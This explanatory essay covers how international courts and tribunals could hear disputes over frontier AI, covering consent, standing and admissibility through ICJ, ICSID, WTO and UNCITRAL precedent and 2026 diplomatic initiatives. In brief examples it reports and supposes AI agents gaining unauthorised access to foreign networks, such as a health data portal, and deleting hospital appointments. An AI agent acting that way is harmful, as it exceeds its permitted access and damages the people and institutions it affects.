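# Who may bring frontier AI disputes before an international body, and when that body may hear them

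## What a frontier AI dispute is and what must be settled before it can be heard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these systems, but people use them in nearly every country. When such a system does damage abroad, or when two governments disagree over a promise about AI, one side may want an outside body to settle the dispute. Under international law, that body could be a court, a tribunal, an arbitral panel, a council or a committee of states. These are all dispute bodies, meaning that they deal with complaints between parties under international rules.

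States have not yet created a dispute body for frontier AI, so a claimant has to go to a body that states founded for another purpose. Such bodies turn away many claims without deciding whether the claimant is right, often because of who the claimant is or because the other side never accepted the body's authority to hear the claim.

In its 1924 *Mavrommatis* judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice in The Hague, defined a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests. Lawyers still cite this definition. A dispute begins when one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. If an AI system breaks into a foreign network and the company behind it apologises, pays compensation and repairs the fault, there has been an incident but there is no dispute for a court to hear.

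### Four kinds of dispute

A state may claim that another state broke an AI treaty. Suppose two countries agree to cap the computing power used in any one training run, and one comes to believe that the other let a company exceed the cap. Existing courts would recognise this kind of case most easily, because both parties are states that signed the treaty. The case is hypothetical, since such caps exist only in draft treaties.

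A state or a person may say that a frontier AI system caused harm across a border. For example, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The affected party (whoever says the system harmed it or put it at risk) can pursue the developer (the company or other organisation that trained or released the system), though many international courts have no power over private companies. Or it can pursue the developer's home state for failing to prevent the harm. This second claim needs different proof, even though the damage is the same.

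A developer may contest a decision by a state or an international agency. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the newest models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic took two models offline on 12 June to comply, but said it did not think the government's security concern warranted the step, according to *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. An American company would ordinarily challenge its own government in an American court, but a foreign-owned developer under the same order might have been able to invoke a treaty.

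Finally, the parties may disagree about what a rule means, even if neither meant to break it. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no definition of an incident. If an American AI agent accidentally accessed a Chinese university's servers and the United States sent no message, the two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the United States had to report it.

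One event can produce several of these claims. The one the claimant brings determines the respondent (the state or company that has to answer it). This matters because most international bodies cannot act without the respondent's agreement.

### Four tests

Before a dispute body considers who is right, the claim has to pass four tests.

1. *General authority.* The body's founding text must allow it to deal with this kind of dispute and this kind of party. The International Court of Justice decides cases only between states, so a hospital cannot sue there, however good its evidence.
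2. *Referral right and standing.* Both concern the claimant. A referral right is the legal power to put a dispute before a body and so oblige it to take the matter up. Standing is the entitlement to bring this particular claim, usually because the claimant's own rights, or a legal interest it shares with others, are at stake. A state can have the right to file cases in general and still lack standing in a quarrel that does not concern it.
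3. *Consent to a case.* The respondent must have agreed that the body may hear this dispute, or a class of disputes that includes it. It may agree after the quarrel has started. More often it did so years before, in a dispute clause, the treaty article in which the parties settle in advance how they will deal with disagreements about that treaty.
4. *Admissibility.* A claim may fall within the body's authority and still be unfit for a hearing now. The usual difficulty is local courts. When a state takes up the injury of one of its citizens or companies, the injured party must generally have tried the courts of the respondent state first.

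An invented case shows how the tests work together. A company in Estria releases an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on the internet by itself. The agent gets into the booking system of a private hospital group in Norland and deletes three weeks of appointments. Both countries belong to a treaty on AI safety that provides for a tribunal, and Norland files a claim there against Estria for failing to supervise the company.

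The tribunal's founding text covers claims between member states about cross-border harm from AI, so the tribunal has general authority over this dispute. Norland may refer the case because any member may file, and it has standing because the hospital group is a Norland company. The group has already sued in Estria and lost its final appeal, so the claim is admissible. But the treaty makes the tribunal optional, and each member must accept it by a separate declaration. Estria ratified the treaty but never made that declaration, so the tribunal cannot hear the case or decide whether Estria's supervision was poor, even though Norland met the other three requirements. Norland can still complain through its diplomats or invite Estria to accept the tribunal for this one case, though Estria has little reason to agree.

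If Estria had made the declaration but the hospital group had never gone to Estria's courts, the tribunal would still dismiss the claim, this time as inadmissible, and Norland could bring it again once the group had tried those courts. If the group filed in its own name, it would have no referral right and would have to persuade its government to act for it. If the founding text excluded military systems and the agent was one, the tribunal would lack general authority, and only a treaty amendment could change that. The claimant's side can fix a skipped court or a wrong claimant itself, but authority and consent depend on what other states are willing to sign.

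In practice, international bodies separate these tests less clearly. For example, if a treaty requires the parties to negotiate before they litigate, its wording determines whether a failure to negotiate is a problem of consent or of admissibility.

Bodies also differ in what they can give a claimant whose case they agree to hear. A binding judgment is a decision that the parties are legally required to carry out. A recommendation is a body's view of what the parties should do, which they are legally free to disregard. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised institution, such as the UN General Assembly. It has no parties and is normally not binding.

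### The leaders' statement of September 2026

Governments discussed international institutions for frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 but said very little about disputes. The most prominent text is a statement that Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They call on companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

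The word "explore" does not commit the leaders to create anything. Their statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, and it neither founds an agency nor fixes the thresholds. The leaders did not set out a complaints procedure or specify who could allege a breach, or before whom. Two of the institution's three functions are still relevant to disputes. If an inspector reported that a country's developers had crossed a threshold, that country could contest the finding. The power to convene states resembles a right to refer disputes, except that a measured capability would trigger it rather than a complaint. The leaders also insist that AI be developed and used in line with international law, but they do not name anyone to decide when it has been violated.

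The first list of signatories has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and named the large AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders had signed by 30 October.

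For claims, which states have not signed matters more than how many have, because a new institution would bind only the states that joined it. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, Mistral AI is French and DeepSeek is Chinese, so if the signatories founded an institution among themselves, most of the states they might want to complain about could remain outside it. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers could get around this by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, namely tests before release and independent audits. Middle powers could in principle also require acceptance of a tribunal, though that goes beyond LaForge and Orr's proposal.

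Some of the absent governments also want an institution. French President Emmanuel Macron called for an international AI organisation within days of the statement, according to an Agence France-Presse dispatch in 24 Chasa, *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. On 9 November he brought together about fifty participants, including the leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, the US Treasury Secretary and executives of seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the signing of a "Paris Call" on AI safety, in which policymakers promise to clarify responsibility for large-scale harm, including across borders. The stated aim is to protect those affected and give companies legal certainty, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

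This text comes closer than any other from the autumn to addressing a claim by an injured person or state against a foreign developer. But it covers who is liable, not where the injured party could bring the claim, and a clear liability rule is of limited use abroad if no body can hear the case. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué also gave no timetable or sanctions.

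Earlier proposals for AI institutions also neglected disputes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus and norm-setting, policy coordination, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Dispute settlement is not one of them, but an individual proposal can still include a complaints procedure within a larger design, so the classification is evidence only of emphasis. The review also records a rival view, common among international lawyers, that existing law already covers AI, including the rules on when a state must answer for a wrongful act. If they are right, a claimant may already have a sound legal basis for its claim, and the four tests become the main obstacle.

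### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, whose consent matters most, chose a separate, bilateral path. After President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the American and Chinese versions side by side, and they differ slightly. China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout and put the next exchange "in" November, where the White House had "by" November. These differences have had no legal consequence so far, but if a treaty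 with a tribunal attached had two official texts with different names for their subject, lawyers would have grounds to dispute what it covered.

Most of the channel's working details are still missing. The White House did not give a starting date, list the incidents that would justify using it or say what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert,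 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quiet intrusion into a government portal would call for an alert on Triolo's reading but might not on Chan's.

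On either reading, the channel is a way to give notice, not a dispute body. No third party decides anything, and a hospital, a developer or a third country cannot use it. It may not become more than that soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

A claimant could still try to use an alert in a later claim before another body, because a government that warns another about a model from its own country partly admits that the event took place and where it came from. Officials who foresee this may prefer to send fewer or vaguer alerts. Triolo made a related point when he said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

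## How a body's general authority differs from consent to a particular case

The United States and China both belong to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but neither has agreed in general to let other states sue it there. If a government wanted to sue either of them over frontier AI, the court would have authority over the subject and be open to both states, but it could not hear the case without the respondent's consent, even if the government had an incident alert as evidence. Lawyers use "jurisdiction" both for what a body may deal with and for what a respondent has accepted, which makes the two easy to confuse.

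### Joining the ICJ and accepting a case

The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* distinguishes access to the Court from acceptance of its jurisdiction (Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, 2014). All UN members have access because they are automatically parties to the Statute, the Court's founding text. Subject matter is rarely an obstacle, since states may bring any dispute about international law, including a claim that a government failed to stop an AI agent on its territory from damaging a foreign network. But the respondent must also consent to the Court's jurisdiction, which it can do in four ways.

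Two states in a dispute can sign a special agreement that submits it to the Court and defines the question. Malaysia and Singapore did this in 2003 over Pedra Branca, and in 2008 the Court found that the island belonged to Singapore. This route avoids arguments over jurisdiction, but both states must want a ruling, and a government that expects to lose seldom wants one.

States can also consent through a dispute clause in a treaty, because Article 36(1) of the Statute gives the Court authority over matters that treaties refer to it. In 2014 the seven governments counted more than 300 treaties with such clauses, and about 40% of the Court's cases had been brought under them. Their model clause lets either party refer a disagreement about the treaty's interpretation or application to the Court if negotiation fails. A state can opt out of the clause when it joins the treaty, but it then cannot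 use the clause against other parties. Under such a clause the Court can decide only questions about that treaty. A state with a grievance about AI must therefore find a treaty between the two states that the other state might have breached, and argue its case in that treaty's terms, even if they fit the grievance badly.

A few treaties send legal disputes of every kind between their parties to the Court. The Pact of Bogotá (1948) does this for a group of Latin American states, and the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes (1957) does it for a group of European ones. In principle, two parties to either treaty could take an AI dispute to the Court without a new agreement.

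A state can also make an optional declaration under Article 36(2), accepting the Court's authority over legal disputes with every other state that has done the same. Iceland made one in February 2026, bringing the total to 75, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*. That is 39% of the UN's 193 members. Because both states in a case need a declaration, only about 15% of all possible pairs of UN members qualify, before accounting for exceptions in the declarations.

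Finally, the respondent can accept after the claimant has filed, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. The Court forwards the application to the respondent and does nothing more unless the respondent agrees. Djibouti sued France this way in 2006, after French authorities refused to hand over a criminal file. France accepted, but only for the claims in the application, so the Court declined to rule on arrest warrants that French judges issued after Djibouti filed. A government confident of its record on AI might accept a case on similar terms to clear its name.

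### When two declarations only partly overlap

Most declarations have exceptions, called reservations. Article 36(3) of the Statute (reprinted in Tomuschat 2019) mentions only reciprocity and time limits, but states have added many others, and the Court has generally given effect to them. Germany, for example, excludes disputes about the deployment of its armed forces abroad.

A reservation also limits the state that made it. The seven governments explain that when that state sues, the respondent can invoke the reservation against it. The Court can therefore hear only disputes that both declarations cover.

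Suppose Estria and Norland, the invented countries from the hospital case, have each made a declaration. Estria's excludes events before 1 January 2026. Norland's excludes disputes about the activities of any state's intelligence services. Norland then sues Estria over three intrusions by Estrian AI agents.

| Incident | Estria's declaration | Norland's declaration | Can the Court hear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
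| An agent copies files from a Norland university, November 2025 | Excludes it by date | Covers it | No |
| An agent deletes hospital appointments, March 2026 | Covers it | Covers it | Yes |
| An agent run by Estria's intelligence service enters Norland's foreign ministry, June 2026 | Covers it | Excludes it | No |

Estria never excluded intelligence matters, but it can use Norland's reservation to block the ministry claim. Norland wrote that reservation to protect its own spies, and has now lost a claim against Estria's spies because of it. If Estria sued Norland over three similar incidents, the Court could again hear only one of them.

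France sued Norway on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds. France's declaration accepting the Court's authority excluded any matter that France itself considered to lie within its national jurisdiction. Norway's declaration had no such exception, but Norway invoked the French one, and the Court dismissed the case on that ground in 1957.

Governments can also change their reservations before a case is filed. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes about its fish conservation measures in part of the northwest Atlantic. Ten months later Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, and in 1998 the Court held that the new reservation prevented it from hearing the case. Canada had also reserved a right to amend its reservations at any time, with effect from the moment it notifies the UN, as the Dutch Treaty Database records. In August 2023 it began requiring other states to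 give at least six months' written notice before filing a case. A government with both clauses therefore has at least six months to exclude a dispute after learning that a case is coming. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny 2026) calls Canada's revised declaration an effective withdrawal. Canada, which signed the leaders' statement on frontier AI, is one of the 75 states with declarations, so that count overstates how many states are really open to being sued.

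### ICSID: membership without any duty to arbitrate

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which the World Bank sponsors, provides for arbitration between states and foreign investors. A company can bring a claim there in its own name. More than 150 states, including the United States and China, have ratified ICSID's founding convention. Under the convention's preamble, no state has to submit any particular dispute "by the mere fact" of having ratified.

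Article 25 of the ICSID Convention requires both general authority and consent. The dispute must be a legal one, arise directly out of an investment, and be between a member state and a national of another member state. Both parties must also consent in writing to submit it to ICSID. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Report of the Executive Directors on the Convention* (1965) calls consent the "cornerstone" of ICSID's jurisdiction but adds that consent alone is not enough. For example, a person who holds the respondent state's nationality cannot bring a claim, even if that person has a second nationality and the state is willing to arbitrate. A claim can therefore fail at ICSID for lack of general authority even though both sides want it heard, whereas the usual problem at the ICJ is a lack of consent.

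The convention allows consent to take several forms. A state and an investor can agree to arbitration in a contract, or in a separate agreement after a dispute arises. The state can also make a general offer in its investment law, which an investor can then accept in writing. Many investment treaties now contain such offers, so a state may have consented to claims from thousands of companies it has never dealt with. Consent must exist when the claim reaches the Centre, and neither party can withdraw it alone.

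The Executive Directors foresaw that investors might take membership as a sign that a government would look favourably on requests to arbitrate. Article 25(4) therefore lets a state announce which classes of dispute it would or would not consider submitting to the Centre. The announcement is for information and is not consent. In 1993, China announced that it would consider submitting only disputes over compensation for expropriation and nationalisation. The Centre's Secretary-General can also refuse to register a claim that is manifestly outside the Centre's jurisdiction. The directors included this power partly to spare governments the embarrassment of proceedings they had not consented to.

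### Who rules on an objection, and what a court can order meanwhile

The judges or arbitrators decide whether a respondent has consented, because advance consent would be worth little if a respondent could end a case by denying that it had consented. Article 36(6) of the ICJ Statute gives this power to the Court, and Article 41 of the ICSID Convention gives it to each tribunal. At the ICJ, an early objection usually suspends work on the merits while the judges hear arguments about jurisdiction, which can add a year or more. If the respondent stays away, neither side wins by default. Article 53 of the Statute still requires the judges to satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction.

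A state worried about an AI system that is still running may not be able to wait that long. It can ask the ICJ for provisional measures, which are binding orders meant to protect the parties' rights until judgment. At this stage the Court needs only prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty clause or declarations the claimant relies on appear, on a first look, to give the Court a basis for hearing the case. The claimant must also show that its rights are plausible, that the measures would protect those rights, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

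Yugoslavia failed the first of these requirements in 1999. It made an optional declaration during NATO's bombing campaign and sued ten NATO members within days, asking the Court to order them to stop. The United Kingdom and Spain had excluded suits by states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, so their declarations gave the Court no basis for an order against them. The United States had no declaration and had opted out of the dispute clause in the Genocide Convention. The Court refused to order any of the ten to stop, and it immediately struck the Spanish and American cases from its list.

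Ukraine passed the test in 2022 but later lost most of its case. It relied on the Genocide Convention's dispute clause, arguing that Russia had used a false allegation of genocide to justify its invasion. In March 2022, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia did not comply. In February 2024, after a full hearing on jurisdiction, the Court held that the convention did not cover Ukraine's claim about the use of force. A state that obtained an urgent order against another country's AI deployment could lose that order in the same way.

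### Serious breaches and absent states

The ICJ held in 2006, in *Armed Activities* (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Rwanda), that it cannot hear a case without the state's consent, however terrible the alleged wrong. Congo accused Rwanda of mass killing, rape and other atrocities in eastern Congo. Rwanda had made no optional declaration, so Congo looked for consent in a long list of treaties. Rwanda had not joined the Convention against Torture, and it had opted out of the dispute clause in the Genocide Convention. The convention on discrimination against women did have a usable clause, but it required negotiation and arbitration to be tried first, and Congo had not done so.

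Congo also argued that no state could opt out of answering for genocide, because the prohibition of genocide is a *jus cogens* rule, one from which states may never depart. The Court held, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. The judges reasoned that a rule's importance does not show that a state has accepted a particular court's jurisdiction. They added that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

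Congo had won against Uganda only weeks earlier, over its conduct in the same region. Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by optional declaration, Uganda in 1963 and Congo in 1989. The Court found Uganda responsible for serious violations and in 2022 ordered it to pay 325 million dollars. It never ruled on Rwanda's conduct, because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction. A government that sued over a frontier AI system should expect the Court to decline the case if the respondent had not consented, however serious the alleged harm.

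A court may also be unable to decide a claim even when every party to the case has consented. In *Monetary Gold* (1954), Italy sued France, the United Kingdom and the United States over gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943 and that belonged to Albania's national bank. Italy wanted the gold as compensation because Albania had nationalised the bank. All four states accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court could not award Italy the gold without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy. Albania was not a party, so the Court declined to rule on Italy's claim.

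This rule matters for frontier AI because several countries may be involved in one system. Suppose a developer in Estria runs its agent from a data centre in Sudmark, a third invented country, and Sudmark has accepted the Court's jurisdiction while Estria has not. Norland might accuse Sudmark of helping Estria to neglect its duty to supervise the developer. To decide that claim, the Court would first have to find that Estria had neglected its duty, so it would refuse. Norland could more safely argue that Sudmark broke a duty of its own, for instance by leaving the servers running after a warning. In a 1992 case about phosphate mining on Nauru, the Court let a claim against Australia go ahead although the United Kingdom and New Zealand had administered the island with it. The judges did not have to decide those two countries' responsibility before deciding Australia's.

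### Consent given once, by joining

Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts its dispute system as a condition of membership and does not have to consent again to each case. A member with a complaint first asks for consultations. If these do not settle the matter within 60 days, it may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members sit, to set up a panel of trade experts. The respondent can block the first request. At the next meeting, the members set up the panel unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to. They adopt the panel's report under the same rule.

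They did not extend the rule to appointments. A single member can block the choice of judges for the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, and the United States did so for years, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the case, and the other members may not adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. The United States filed such an appeal in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Some members, including the European Union, China and Japan but not the United States, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

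Because members consented when they joined, a respondent could not block a case from opening. But members could still veto appointments, and one of them used that veto to halt the final stage. An AI tribunal with the same weakness would be vulnerable to any large member that disliked its rulings.

### A tribunal that separates joining from consenting

Governments are negotiating a new permanent court for investors' claims and have had to decide how far joining it should count as consent. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, discussed a draft statute for the court in 2026, with American and Chinese delegates attending. Article 14 limits the tribunal to international investment disputes that the parties have consented in writing to submit, and this consent is separate from joining. The tribunal would decide its own jurisdiction, and its registrar could refuse a claim manifestly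 outside it. Electing a judge would take a two-thirds majority that is also a majority of all members, so no single government could block appointments until no judges remained, as the United States did at the WTO.

An earlier version, UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a standing mechanism* (2025), shows how consent might work. A state would send the registrar a list of its investment treaties, either when it ratified the statute or later, and accept the tribunal for disputes under those treaties. Each government could therefore choose which treaties to cover, and could join, nominate judges and vote on the budget without listing any.

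A difficulty arises when two states make different choices. Suppose Estria and Norland have an investment treaty and both join the tribunal, but only Estria lists the treaty. A Norland company sues Estria. The company and Estria have both agreed to let the tribunal hear disputes under the treaty, but Norland has not. According to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026), delegates meeting in Vienna in March were divided on whether such a claim should go ahead. Some said it should not, because Estria would in effect be changing a shared treaty on its own. Others pointed out that some treaties let the investor and the state choose any forum they like. The delegates asked the secretariat to draft a procedure by which Estria would seek Norland's express consent, either for all disputes under the treaty or case by case. One objection was that investors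 would not know, when they invested, whether the tribunal would be available.

Delegates in Vienna agreed more broadly that the tribunal should displace all other remedies only if both parties to a treaty expressly chose this; silence would not be enough. They planned a separate appeals tribunal and observed that joining it would not automatically mean consenting to appeals. They also considered letting a state that had never joined accept the main tribunal's jurisdiction for a single case. This would fill gaps in the tribunal's coverage, but some delegates feared that governments would then have less reason to join and pay.

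The draft also lets any member leave at any time, though a departing member must continue with cases that have already begun. The Vienna delegates disagreed about the notice period. A long period might lead investors to rush to file, but a period of 30 or 60 days could prevent a claimant from filing if its treaty required it to wait before suing.

None of this is law yet. UNCITRAL finalised the statute of an advisory centre for investment disputes in July 2026, but the tribunal was still under discussion when delegates met in Vietnam in September, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam hosts UNCITRAL Working Group III intersessional meeting for first time*. Anyone drafting a tribunal for frontier AI would also have to decide whether each state may pick the treaties or types of dispute it accepts. More states may join if they can, but a claimant would have to check two lists before it knows whether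 it can bring a case.

### What the United States and China have accepted

The United States made an optional declaration in 1946 and ended it after failing to stop a case brought by Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued in April 1984 over US support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude disputes with Central American states from its declaration, with immediate effect. But the declaration promised six months' notice of termination, and the Court held the United States to that promise. The United States argued that it did not have to give notice because Nicaragua could end its own declaration at once. The Court rejected this argument because reciprocity applies to the scope of what states have accepted, not to formal conditions such as notice. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and gave notice in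 October that it was ending its declaration. It lost the case in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

Later American withdrawals followed a similar pattern. Germany and Mexico used an optional protocol to the consular relations treaty to win cases over foreign prisoners whom American officials had not told of their right to consular help. The United States withdrew from that protocol in March 2005. In 2018, after Palestine sued over the American embassy in Jerusalem, the United States left the equivalent protocol on diplomatic relations and, in the same month, announced that it was ending a 1955 friendship treaty that Iran had used to sue it. Other treaties remain in force, and the older commercial treaties with Germany and Japan, for instance, still have clauses that refer disputes to the ICJ. Those governments could try to bring a claim about an American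 AI system under these treaties, though it would be an awkward fit for texts written in the 1950s.

China has given other states fewer ways to bring a case against it. In 1972, a year after it took over China's seat at the UN, the government in Beijing disowned the optional declaration that the Nationalist government had made in 1946. It has usually opted out of clauses that would send treaty disputes to the ICJ. One exception is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose parties must accept the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal. China ratified it in 1996 and in 2006 used its right to exclude disputes on certain subjects, including maritime boundaries and military activities.

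The Philippines began an arbitration against China under that convention in 2013, over the South China Sea. China refused to appoint an arbitrator or attend, and said the dispute was really about sovereignty and boundaries, which lay outside the tribunal's authority. The arbitrators went ahead without China. They held that most of the claims concerned neither sovereignty nor boundaries, but declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine ships at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities. In 2016 they decided most of the remaining points for the Philippines. China called the award null and void and has not complied with it.

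The United States and China have therefore both accepted compulsory procedures at some point. They also belong to the WTO, where they have brought many cases against each other. The United States has tended to withdraw from such procedures after losing or being sued, while China has tried to exclude sensitive subjects from the start. Either practice could leave a claimant in a frontier AI dispute without a respondent, because governments treat the most capable models as a matter of national security.

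### The case for compulsory jurisdiction

Supporters of compulsory jurisdiction want every state in a treaty to accept its court or tribunal in advance, as WTO members do. Much of their case is that before an accident, a government does not know for certain whether it will be the claimant or the respondent. Afterwards, the respondent knows exactly what it stands to lose and can refuse consent. The seven governments also argue that a treaty regime is usually stronger if it offers a way forward when negotiations fail.

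The argument about timing is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the United States and China host the leading developers and can guess that they would usually be the defendants. They could still benefit from a tribunal if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, or the reverse. But each can already put pressure on the other directly, by means that Norland does not have.

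Persuasion alone has achieved little. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General began a campaign to get more states to make declarations accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The seven governments counted about 70 declarations in 2014, and there were 75 in March 2026. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one. France ended its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests, and Russia has never made one.

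The WTO is the best evidence on the other side. The United States and China accepted its panels because the trade benefits of membership depended on it. An AI treaty would have to offer something of comparable value, perhaps the market access that LaForge and Orr suggest as leverage for safety requirements. Even then, the fate of the Appellate Body suggests that a powerful member may disable a tribunal rather than leave it. A narrow clause would commit both governments to less, so they might accept a ruling on whether one of them should have reported an incident long before they accepted one on who must pay for it.

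Drafters could also require the most important states to ratify before the body can start work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because some of those states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Some UNCITRAL delegates preferred the opposite approach for their investment tribunal and suggested starting with 10 to 30 ratifications, in the hope that more states would follow. Other delegates wanted 60, 75 or more.

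A small AI tribunal could hear claims between its members about data centres on their territory, or about companies there that deploy foreign models. But if it followed *Monetary Gold*, it could not decide a claim that depended on whether the United States or China had supervised a developer properly without that state's consent. Its members would have to base their claims on what the host or deploying state itself did.

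## Claims by states, for their own injury or a shared interest

If an AI agent deletes a private hospital's appointments, the hospital bears the loss, but only a state can sue over it at the ICJ and in most other international courts. The state can base its claim on an injury to itself, an injury to one of its nationals, or a duty that the respondent owes to every party to a treaty. In each case, it must also explain why another state is responsible for what a private company's system did.

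### Injury to the state or to its nationals

A state suffers direct injury when its own rights are infringed by another state, for example through damage to government property or a broken treaty promise. If Estria's intelligence service used an AI agent to break into Norland's tax office, Norland could bring an international claim without first going to Estria's courts, because one government does not have to submit to another's courts.

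If the agent harms a private hospital group instead, Norland can pursue a claim for the group's injury. Lawyers call this diplomatic protection, although it covers lawsuits as well as diplomacy. In *Mavrommatis*, the Permanent Court reasoned that a state bringing such a claim asserts its own right to have its nationals treated lawfully. The claim therefore belongs to the state, which may refuse to bring it, settle it for a small sum or, under the traditional rule, keep any compensation.

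The injured party must have the claimant state's nationality, normally both at the time of the injury and when the state presents the claim. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a power company that Spanish courts had declared bankrupt. The ICJ dismissed the claim because the company was incorporated in Canada. If the Norland hospital group had placed its booking system in a subsidiary incorporated in Sudmark, Sudmark would normally have to bring any claim for damage to the subsidiary.

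The requirement to try the respondent's courts first has exceptions. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, listed several in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. One applies when the local courts offer no reasonable prospect of redress. Another, written partly with cross-border pollution in mind, applies when the injured person had no relevant connection with the responsible state. A hospital that had never dealt with an Estrian company could argue that this second exception applies if the company's agent broke into its network from abroad. The argument would be weaker if the hospital had licensed the agent under a contract governed by Estrian law. The articles are not a treaty, so a cautious claimant would still try the Estrian courts if it could afford to.

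A treaty can make this step unnecessary by giving the state a right of its own. In Mexico's case against the United States over consular help for prisoners, the ICJ held in 2004 that the prisoners' rights and Mexico's own were interdependent, so Mexico could sue before the prisoners had exhausted their appeals. An AI treaty that required governments to report incidents to each other would give Norland a similar right to sue over a missing report.

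### Belgium v. Senegal

Some breaches injure no other state in particular. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in 1960 over apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia. The ICJ dismissed the case in 1966 because neither country had a legal interest of its own. Many governments were outraged. In *Barcelona Traction* four years later, the judges wrote that some duties are the concern of all states, but they did not say whether any state could therefore sue.

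The ICJ (2012) answered that question for one treaty in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture and other crimes, had lived in Senegal since his overthrow in 1990. From 2000, victims, some of them Belgians of Chadian origin, filed complaints with courts in Senegal and Belgium, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012). A Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant in 2005. Senegal neither tried Habré nor extradited him, and Belgium sued under the Convention against Torture.

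Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims was Belgian at the time of the acts. Belgium accepted this but argued that it had a special interest because its own courts were pursuing Habré, and that in any case every party to the convention could demand compliance. The Court accepted the second argument and did not rule on the first. It reasoned that all the parties share an interest in preventing torture and punishing torturers, so each owes all the others a duty to investigate suspects on its territory and, if it does not extradite them, to submit their cases for prosecution. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*. The Court added that if a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could sue.

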